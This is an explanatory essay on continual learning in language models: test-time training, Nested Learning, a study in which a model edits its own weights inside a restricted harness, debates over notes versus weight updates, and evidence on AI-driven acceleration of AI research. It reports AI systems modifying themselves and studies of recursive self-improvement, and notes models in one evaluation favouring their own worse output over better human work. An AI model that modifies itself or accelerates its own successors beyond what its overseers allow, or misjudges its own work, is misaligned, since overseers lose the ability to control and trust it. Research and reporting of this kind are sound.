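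The same Google group then tried to bridge the gap between memory that changes with every token and weights that never change. In *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), they describe the transformer as a system with two extreme speeds. Attention takes in new information at every token, and the feed-forward layers take in none after training. They replace each feed-forward layer with a chain of several, and layer number i in the chain updates its weights θᵢ once every Cᵢ tokens:

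θᵢ ← θᵢ − (the sum of η∇L(θᵢ; x_t) over the last Cᵢ tokens)

If one layer updates every 512 tokens and another every 2,048, then over 8,192 tokens the fast layer changes 16 times and the slow one 4 times. When the subject changes, the fast layer soon loses information about the earlier subject, but the slow layer may still have it. A conventional transformer block is the special case of a single layer that never updates.

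They built two models on this principle. Hope combines the chain with a version of Titans and has no global attention. Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward layers. The table compares models the group trained from scratch. The last two rows give accuracy on texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% | – |
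| Finding one hidden number | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% | 94.4% |
| Finding the right line among many similar ones | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 60.8% |

Hope does better than the transformer on general language tests but much worse at exact recall. Hope-Attention recalls as well as the transformer, so layers that update at different speeds can work alongside attention. But the transformer may have been a weak baseline. It found a simple passkey in only 79.8% of 16,000-token texts, while Tandon and colleagues' 3-billion-weight transformer found it every time.

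The clearest test of forgetting used Llama 3 models. The group converted their trained feed-forward layers into chains and trained them further on 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. On each language alone, ordinary in-context learning did about as well as the new layers or slightly worse. When the languages came one after the other, the ordinary model did roughly as well as it had without the material. The version with three extra levels of memory kept almost all of its single-language ability, and versions with fewer levels kept less.

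This is good evidence that a range of speeds reduces forgetting within one stream of text, but not that a model could learn this way for months. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training and similar methods as in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears with the context.

### A model that edits its own weights

All the methods described so far change weights with gradient descent or a close relative of it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that alters the model, but in both that study and SEAL, the model supplied only data and settings for a fixed training procedure. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues removed the training procedure by giving a language model access to its own weights and letting it write code to change them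 directly.

The model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open hybrid model with 27 billion weights. It uses Gated DeltaNet in 48 of its 64 layers and full attention in the other 16. Its main weakness on mathematics problems was often failing to stop. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model can then run up to 200 pieces of Python code, which may read and replace its weights, and request up to 20 runs of the network. A run can compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems, or return the network's internal vectors for chosen texts. The software blocks any code that computes gradients or uses an optimizer. It also rejects edits that only rescale a whole matrix, which would act like a change in how randomly the model picks tokens. The copy of the model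 that does the editing runs on the original weights throughout, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

In an early session, the model compared its internal vectors for 20 answers that had finished with those for 20 that had run out of tokens. It took the direction u from the first average to the second and weakened it slightly in the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

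This reduces the part of the output that points along u by 5%. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The main experiment had eight more sessions and a stricter check. Fan and colleagues set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not see, and the software tested each finished edit on 256 of them. The model then saw the result and either submitted or withdrew the edit. Submitted edits were then tested on the same 490 problems, using a statistical test the researchers had fixed in advance.

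| Session | Edit | Gain on the hidden practice problems | Decision | Gain on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step setting by 3.0 in 7 recurrent layers | 2.5 points | Submitted | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtracted one direction from the output of layer 63 | 6.6 points | Submitted | 4.0 points |
| 3, 4, 7 | None that passed the model's own tests | – | Withdrawn | – |
| 5 | Changed how fast the state fades in layer 62 | 0.2 points | Withdrawn | – |
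| 6 | Changed how fast the state fades in 9 layers | 0.2 points | Withdrawn | – |
| 8 | Raised the time-step setting by 0.5 in all 48 recurrent layers | 2.5 points | Submitted | 6.6 points |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could be. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on the check, so it was a poor guide to the size of the gain.

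The eight sessions did not form an improvement loop, because none of them worked on a model that an earlier session had improved. Each started from the original weights and differed from the others only in its random seed, and each new edit replaced the one before. Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the sessions. That is true, but three independent gains will come in rising order by chance one time in six.

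The edits also seem to have helped the model finish more of its answers without improving its reasoning. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, compared with 28.8% after the session 2 edit and 26.1% after the session 8 edit. Accuracy divided by the share of answers that finished is 86% in all three cases. The edits are still useful, because an unfinished answer is useless to a user, but they fix one fault without adding knowledge.

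The evaluation covered only mathematics, so it can't show whether the edits harmed other abilities. According to the model, the edit from session 8 makes the recurrent layers forget faster, so recall over long texts would be the first thing to check. A pure transformer has no setting for how fast it forgets, but the method used to edit layers 8 and 63 would work on one.

### Repairing a damaged copy

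Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could find and repair a fault in a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one feed-forward matrix in layer 30 of the copy with random numbers 200 times as large as usual. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems. The undamaged model was told only that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162 anywhere else. The model then capped every weight in that matrix, and in 19 others that were healthy, at 15 times the typical size.

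| Test | Damaged | Repaired | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mathematics problems | 0% | 33.0% | 58.5% |
| 600 problems with images | 7.3% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on images, which no session had used, but only 56% on mathematics. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought mathematics accuracy to 55.0%, so the changes to the healthy matrices lowered it by 22 points.

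The repair shrank the eight damaged rows without restoring their original values. They were about 210 times their normal size after the damage and about 10 times after the repair. The researchers had already found that noise 20 times the normal size barely affected accuracy on easy problems. The network can evidently do without those rows, as long as their values aren't large enough to disrupt the rest of it.

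Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. Nine out of ten pieces of code from the 2-billion-weight version produced errors, and the model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight version made 17 comparisons in which its edited weights solved nothing, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion-weight version added random noise to its weights and submitted the result, which cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The results fit that conclusion, but they include only one complete session per task for each smaller model, and most of the larger model's sessions produced nothing worth keeping.

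### Architecture or training method?

The methods differ in how long a change lasts and in how much of the network the developers had to redesign.

| Method | Largest model | How long the change lasts | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion weights | Until later training overwrites it | None, apart from the add-on |
| Test-time training | 3 billion | One text | Local attention and a second feed-forward layer |
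| Titans | 1.3 billion in the tests above | One text | A new memory module |
| Hope | 8 billion, converted from Llama 3 | One stream of text in the tests | Feed-forward chains, and in one version no global attention |
| Self-rewriting | 27 billion | Permanently | None |

The two methods with lasting effects needed no new architecture. Even where developers did change the network, updating the weights during use mattered more than the redesign. Tandon and colleagues measured a loss of 2.827 for a plain transformer with 760 million weights and 2.825 for their modified network with the updates switched off. With the updates on, the loss fell to 2.805, so the updates accounted for about nine tenths of the total improvement.

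Architecture still affects how much computation an update takes and how much old knowledge it overwrites. A model can store new knowledge without overwriting the old if it has a separate layer that never changes, or several layers that change at different speeds. Developers can add such layers to an existing transformer, as the Llama experiment shows. Behrouz and colleagues would object to the question, since they regard an architecture and its training procedure as one system of nested learning problems. The delta rule supports their view because it is both a recurrent layer and a gradient step.

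Live updating therefore looks mainly like a problem of training method. Methods that update with little computation while reading lose what they have learned when the text ends. Methods that make lasting changes do so in separate sessions, and they either make the model forget earlier lessons or have so far corrected only one kind of fault. None of the experiments here made a long series of lasting updates to a large model and then checked whether it had kept all its earlier abilities. A different architecture wouldn't by itself prevent forgetting, since the two-weight network that forgot task A had neither attention nor a recurrent state.

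## Do models need changing weights, or will notes and long context do?

Developers have five ways to give a released model new information without updating its weights during use. Researchers disagree about whether better versions of these methods could make such updates unnecessary. Much of the disagreement is about how much a model has to learn after release.

| Substitute | How it works | How the information gets lost |
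|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The model uses the instructions, examples and documents in its current context | The session ends |
| Notes | The model writes text files, and software loads them into later sessions | The notes omit it, or a later session misreads them |
| Compaction | When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from that | Each summary drops details |
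| Retrieval | Software searches a store of documents and copies passages into the context | The search misses the right passage |
| Periodic retraining | The developer trains on newer data and releases new weights to everyone | Later training overwrites it |

All of these except retraining work through the context. A network computes its output as f(θ, c), where θ is the weights and c is the context, so if θ is fixed, only a different c can change the model's behavior. Web search in ChatGPT is an everyday example of retrieval, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer.

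Compaction, which means summarizing the context when it fills up, matters most in long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could hold 200,000 tokens in its context, and the evaluation group METR let it use up to 8 million on one task, or 40 full contexts. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would survive all 39 summaries only 14% of the time. Writing the detail to a file avoids this loss, but then the model has to open the right file at the right moment.

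### A frozen network that imitates a learner

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher, argues that these substitutes can't do the whole job. He starts from systems that plainly learn over time, such as the network that DeepMind trained in 2013 to play Atari games. It began with random weights and improved without an expert to copy. Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict that network's moves over a million updates, then freezes the transformer and lets it play on. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the network it copied, but not to keep improving as that network would have done. His argument comes down to five premises:

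1. Continual learning in the full sense means gaining new ways of thinking that build on one another for years. Keeping track of events is not enough.
2. If the weights are frozen, whatever a model gains in use has to sit in its context and its activations, the numbers it computes from that context.
3. Training by imitation finds the closest match to the data among the things a transformer can compute. An ideal learner that searched through all possible programs would find the Atari network's learning method itself, but no real computer can do that.
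4. A transformer's activations can't reproduce millions of weight updates that build on one another.
5. Letting the model write notes and run thousands of times doesn't help, because every run reads the notes with the same weights.

Byrnes concludes that a frozen model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a known subject, but not the years-long process of creating a new one. He does not conclude that language models are weak or that they can't lead to superintelligence. His argument does not cover software that retrains a model's weights on its own output.

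### How much learning fits into one pass

The second premise is true, but activations can do some real learning. Take a model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights at zero and two examples, in which the input (1, 0) should give 2 and (0, 1) should give 3. One gradient step with η = 1 on half the squared error, added up over the examples, sets the weights to

w = 2·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) = (2, 3)

so the input (1, 1) now gives 5. Linear attention gets the same answer without changing any weight. If the example inputs are the keys, their answers are the values and (1, 1) is the query, the output is 1·2 + 1·3 = 5. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can learn to imitate gradient steps in this way.

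A second gradient step needs the result of the first, so it takes another layer. If the second example is instead (1, 1), which should give 5, the right weights are still (2, 3), but the inputs now overlap, and one step with η = 1 gives (7, 5). Steps with η = 0.5 converge, but the slowest part of the error takes 22 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value. Layers that approximate a more efficient method would need fewer steps. Still, a network with 48 layers can take only about 48 steps in sequence, and the Atari network took a million steps.

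The fourth premise therefore looks sound for a single pass. But the limit comes from the transformer's depth and would be the same if its weights came from reinforcement learning, which makes the third premise less important. Today's leading models have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and long tasks reward a model that learns as it goes. Byrnes takes no position on how much of those models' ability comes from imitation. He accepts that a recurrent network with a state of a billion numbers could in principle store another learner's weights in that state and update them at every token, but he doubts that training would find such a solution or that it could run without enormous overhead.

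Some experiments have tried to train networks that can keep learning after their weights are frozen. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on records of other agents' learning could improve at new tasks within its context. Byrnes thinks the transformer may simply have picked up good strategies from the records. He suggests testing this by cutting off each record before the original agent reaches its best play, then checking whether the transformer gets better than anything in the records. A later system, OmniRL, was trained on many randomly generated tasks and then learned unfamiliar ones, but it did not beat good agents trained only for those tasks. These results are evidence that a frozen network can learn over short stretches, but no one has demonstrated learning over a million steps.

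### Whether notes can carry understanding

The fifth premise matters most in practice. In theory, a transformer can overcome its limit on depth by writing enough intermediate tokens. Byrnes replies that a model could use those tokens to simulate a computer step by step without understanding the program.

To illustrate the difficulty, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions the books don't answer directly. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the network has to work through that whole chain in every pass. A person who studied the same books for months would change as she read, so a page that baffled her in the first week would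 be easy by the tenth.

Defenders of written reasoning reply that the model can write itself a better explanation. Suppose a new idea rests on a chain of ten steps, and the model needs six layers to work out each step from the one before. One pass would need 60 layers, more than Marin has. If a note restates the fifth step in terms the network already knows, and reading the note takes six layers, the next pass needs only 36. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that suit the model's early layers and teach the model to try a different explanation when one fails.

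Byrnes answers that such a note is just another textbook page, and that a network that has never seen a matrix can't understand eigenvectors from any page in one pass. The early layers of the next pass receive the results of the deeper processing that produced the note only through its words.

The dispute is about whether a network can restate new ideas compactly in terms of old ones. Notes worked in the swapping experiments because the running result, the order of five objects, fits into a few tokens. A field of mathematics can't be summarized that briefly, but much of it breaks down into definitions that one can apply without recalling the proofs behind them. Notes will probably help a model more than Byrnes thinks, but the resources needed will rise steeply as the number of ideas grows. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, though a lab could do so with a filtered training set.

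### How far notes and long context could go

The optimistic case for notes is that most jobs don't require original discoveries, so a model that knows nearly everything in print mainly needs to learn how one company works. Suppose a model can hold 1 million tokens and reserves half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half lasts 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day and puts the details in files that it opens when needed, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will have released a stronger model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

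Present models do this unevenly. To write a good note, a model has to separate what it learned in the session from what any fresh copy would already know. Some models also bring up notes where they don't belong. Developers could train the skill directly. A model finishes a task and writes notes m, and then fresh copies attempt further tasks with those notes in their context. The reward would be

R = s₀ + s₁ + … + s_k − λ·|m|

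where s₀ is the score on the first task, s₁ to s_k are the later scores, |m| is the length of the notes and λ sets the penalty for length. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The proposal is an untested sketch that resembles SEAL, except that the helpful text stays in the context instead of going into the weights.

A 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's series of interviews and essays, sets out a bolder version. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a long enough context could hold those six months. This would take a lot of memory. A teacher or someone else who talks a lot produces about 10 million tokens of speech a year, so half a year of speech alone comes to 5 million. At Marin's 37 kB per token, the cache would take up 184 GB, nearly all the memory of one of the processors that trained Marin. At the 197 kB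 of a more conventional design, it would take up 983 GB. A LoRA add-on of typical size takes up about 19 MB, however much text it was trained on, but it can't reproduce that text word for word.

Frequent retraining could bring models closer to continual learning. In a discussion that Patel hosted, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. According to 张's Chinese report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, the three guests expect the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

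The obstacle, O'Neill said, is that after hundreds of small updates aimed at one company or task, a model starts to lose general abilities. This happens whether developers train it on example answers or train it to match a stronger model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Another guest, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, thinks that a base model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers train a new one.

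### Context and weight updates on the same tasks

Few experiments directly compare updating a model's weights with keeping information in its context, and the results depend on the task. Context is far better for exact recall, as Tandon and colleagues found in a passkey test, but their model with weight updates predicted text slightly better overall.

Context also seems better for drawing conclusions from a few new facts. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models trained on a new fact such as "A is faster than B" often couldn't conclude that B is slower than A, but usually could when the fact was in their context. Training worked better when a model had first written out such inferences, which fits the SEAL results, where training on a passage helped much more once the model had added its own.

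Weight updates do better when lessons interfere with one another. In the two-language test of Behrouz and colleagues, for example, layers that updated at several speeds retained far more than ordinary in-context learning did. The group also tested its designs on BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through very long texts. Titans stayed above 90% accuracy at 1 million tokens and Hope at 10 million, while GPT-4 failed between 128,000 and 256,000. The comparison favors the new designs, because the group first trained them on the task and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

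A practical system would probably use both, with recent or exact material in the context and habits and general lessons in the weights.

### Is there an overhang?

People who expect weight updates soon sometimes speak of an overhang, meaning that the methods already exist and only need to be scaled up. Present models have two large memories, their weights and their context, but no way to move information from one to the other. Titans and Hope offer a way to do this, and Jeff Dean of Google has mentioned Titans as something that future Gemini models could use. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented another method, a network that reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA add-on for it, without any gradient steps on the document.

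If one of these methods works at scale, the gain could be large. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. That length doubled about every seven months for several years, then about every four to five months from 2024. Many people attribute the speed-up to reinforcement learning. Lasting memory might bring a similar acceleration, because repeated compaction now hurts models' performance on long tasks. Private weights for each user would be expensive, so early customers would probably be companies that pay for one updated copy to serve all their staff.

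The evidence from small models doesn't yet support much confidence. Behrouz's group trained its largest Hope model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, while Marin was trained on 180 times as many. Suitable data is also scarce. Long training texts are mostly finished books and papers, which rarely show someone trying something, failing and improving over months, so they give a model few examples of how people learn.

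Specialists disagree too. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that Google's Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to random values. It mainly addresses a related problem, that networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton has also co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously.

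Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in August 2025 that the problem was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others doubted that a solution was necessary. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the publication Transformer, expects scaling current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

### Patel's change of mind

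Patel did much to make this a public argument. In June 2025 he published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". His first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the frontier labs did was that models don't learn on the job. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast and found it hard to get ordinary, humanlike work out of them.

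In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was still skeptical of the labs' approach. He argued that if a humanlike learner were close, there would be little point in training models on one office skill after another. In a passage that a reader quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years (about 2030 to 2035).

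Patel has since shortened his forecast considerably. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him, including an AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence of AI finding profound new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability.

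Patel hasn't concluded that notes or long context are enough. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He remarked that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he has changed his estimate of how long this obstacle will last. Because AI research has many goals that a computer can check, he expects models to become excellent at it while they remain poor at most jobs, and then to produce successors that learn as generally as people do. He proposes measuring, among other things, how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which tests learning directly.

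This makes the missing ability a target for automated research, though models that lack it would have to do that research. O'Neill suspects that a much better learner may require new basic techniques that present models may be unable to invent. Patel's shorter forecast depends on present models needing only the persistence and breadth of knowledge that worked in mathematics.

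## Are transformers enough for recursive self-improvement?

Patel expects models that can't learn on the job to do the research that gives their successors that ability. This is one position in a wider dispute about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. People who think transformers will fall short of it usually give some version of this argument:

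1. Recursive self-improvement requires lasting learning, judgment about which research to pursue, and original ideas.
2. Systems built on transformers lack these abilities.
3. More compute, or more training of the present kind, won't supply them.

If all three premises are true, transformers can assist human researchers but can't replace them. The argument holds if even one ability is necessary, missing and out of reach, so each of the three abilities has to be examined separately.

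### Does the research need these abilities?

The ability to keep learning after training is the easiest to do without. A lab releases a new model every few months and can train it on the records of its predecessor's experiments, so each model can learn from the previous one's work. Between releases, a model can consult notes from earlier work, so only the lessons that nobody recorded are lost.

A model can make up for poor judgment by running more experiments, if each one takes little compute. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of a model's. The model then needs five times as many experiments for each success. That hardly matters when an experiment takes five minutes on one processor. But if a lab has enough compute for only 20 large trials a year, the researcher's ideas will yield two successes on average and the model's 0.4.

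Some kinds of progress need more originality than others. Most refinements to the transformer since 2017 were modest changes that a persistent search could find. The switch from the LSTM to attention, which brought the steeper scaling line, was not that kind of change. Self-improvement could therefore continue for a while with ordinary ideas, but might stall once they ran out.

People can supply whatever the models lack, but progress is then limited by how fast people work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modeled how much faster coding helps when other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on everything else, and every result needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work and finish twice as many results, but no more. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree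 with his assumptions.

The first premise is therefore roughly right for self-improvement that continues without people, but too strong for research that AI merely speeds up.

### Do present systems lack them?

Commercial models don't retain what they learn in use, mostly because developers freeze their weights. Even the model that rewrote its own weights in Fan and colleagues' study gained no new knowledge.

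The best evidence on judgment comes from Epoch AI, which gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

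In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious fault for self-improvement, because a system that can't recognize better work may keep the worse version. But Epoch studies the AI industry, so its tasks are closer to an analyst's job than to training a model, and graders who work there may favor its house style.

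But recent results in mathematics make it hard to argue that current AI systems can't do long and original work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's model Claude had written the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

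Alpöge did guide the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, at least until the final stage. Neither company has disclosed the architecture of these systems, so the proofs may be evidence for hybrids rather than for transformers alone.

A computer can also check whether a proof is right, which isn't true of much research. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, without knowing beforehand which are promising. Some AI research works like this, because a program can measure the loss of a small network. But no program can determine whether a benchmark measures the right thing, whether a result from a small model will hold at a thousand times the compute, or which of ten possible projects deserves the next month of work.

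### Would more scale or training supply them?

Confident claims about what these systems can't do have not held up well. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and programmer, said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts. By July 2026, according to The Information, Noam Brown of OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research.

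Epoch's test gives another reason to think that training matters. Astra and Fable roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, yet Fable scored 17 points higher on the staff's work. If both are transformers, the gap comes from something other than the basic architecture, such as data, training or size, all of which a lab can change.

The case against is that useful feedback is too scarce. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and good research decisions take a long time to score. One processor can run 288 five-minute experiments in a day. But Marin's run took nearly four months, so a cluster that did only runs of that length would produce about three results a year, far too few to train judgment about large runs directly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a related point in January 2026 about AlphaZero, the company's program that taught itself chess and Go. In Axios'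 *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, he called the real world "way messier, way more complicated than the game".

Models might still learn judgment from cheap experiments and apply it to expensive ones, as people do. Nobody has shown how well this works.

The third premise looks safest for lasting learning, since a frozen model won't keep learning however large it is, but fixing that requires a new training method, not necessarily a new network. The argument is strongest today for judgment, but even there it is a claim about present models that no theorem supports.

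### Good enough to find a successor

The rival argument is that even if transformers can never do everything, they can speed up research, a better design or training method exists, and faster research will find it while the speed-up lasts. Richard Socher, who has founded a company to automate AI research, summarized the argument to Axios as "AI is code, and AI can code". The essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* takes the same view and predicts that people won't design the next architecture without AI's help.

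Architecture suits automated search in that the loss gives each candidate a score, but it is also a poor fit because a successor with a steeper scaling line can look worse in every small test. The excess losses at small sizes in the earlier example of two crossing curves are as follows.

| Compute | Transformer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

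A program that keeps whichever design has the lower loss would reject the rival at all three sizes, even though the rival's loss fell by 50% over this range and the transformer's by only 37%. If the smallest run takes five minutes, the largest takes a little over eight hours on the same processor. An automated search could therefore look for a change of slope if a person or model chose to make it do so, but the measurement is delicate, partly because the program has to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

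### What AI has found in AI so far

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is an automated search in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, software scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

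AlphaEvolve also made one piece of the software that trains Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. That piece must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that. Another of AlphaEvolve's discoveries recovered 0.7% of Google's total compute. Savings of 1% are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small next to the yearly gains from better methods.

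Later that year a Chinese group applied the idea to architecture. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu, Nan and colleagues describe a system that ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 linear-attention designs that beat its human-made baseline. All 106 were found using small models and belong to one known family of designs.

Karpathy's AutoResearch, released in March 2026, is a 630-line program that lets an agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment, read the result and try again. Karpathy ran it on his own training recipe, which he had already tuned carefully. It found about 20 improvements that added up and carried over to larger models, cutting the time to match GPT-2 by 11%. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, let it run overnight on a different model. After 37 experiments the score had risen by 19%, and a model with 0.8 billion weights was beating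 one with 1.6 billion. Lütke's result reflects how little tuning the recipe had received as much as it reflects the agent's ability.

By November 2026, labs were using AI extensively in their own research, but with limits. METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there did describe "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). No AI-found change made public so far is comparable to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Most are small improvements to existing methods.

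### Has research sped up?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. It also reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

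On November 29, DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a looser meaning than AI that improves itself without human scientists.

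Both statements can be true. Suppose AI raised the research staff's output by 30% this year while the remaining problems became 30% harder. Progress would continue at its old rate, with no acceleration to measure, but without AI it would have slowed. A finding of acceleration would also have consequences in a safety report that it wouldn't have in an interview about new products. And the company has reason to talk up self-improvement. Its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said it is becoming a key part of the investment case for AI and conceded that present revenue can't justify the spending, The Next Web reported. The October figures deserve more weight because they include a measured rate.

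The strongest evidence of an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

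METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's rate of research has gone from 1 to 2, then AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the rate would have reached 1.2 without it. AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers. That may mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The benchmarks are also close to saturated. Most important, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

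Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research. The company's filing to sell shares to the public stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed a related early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in that review.

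Some close observers had expected a much smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### When does improvement feed on itself?

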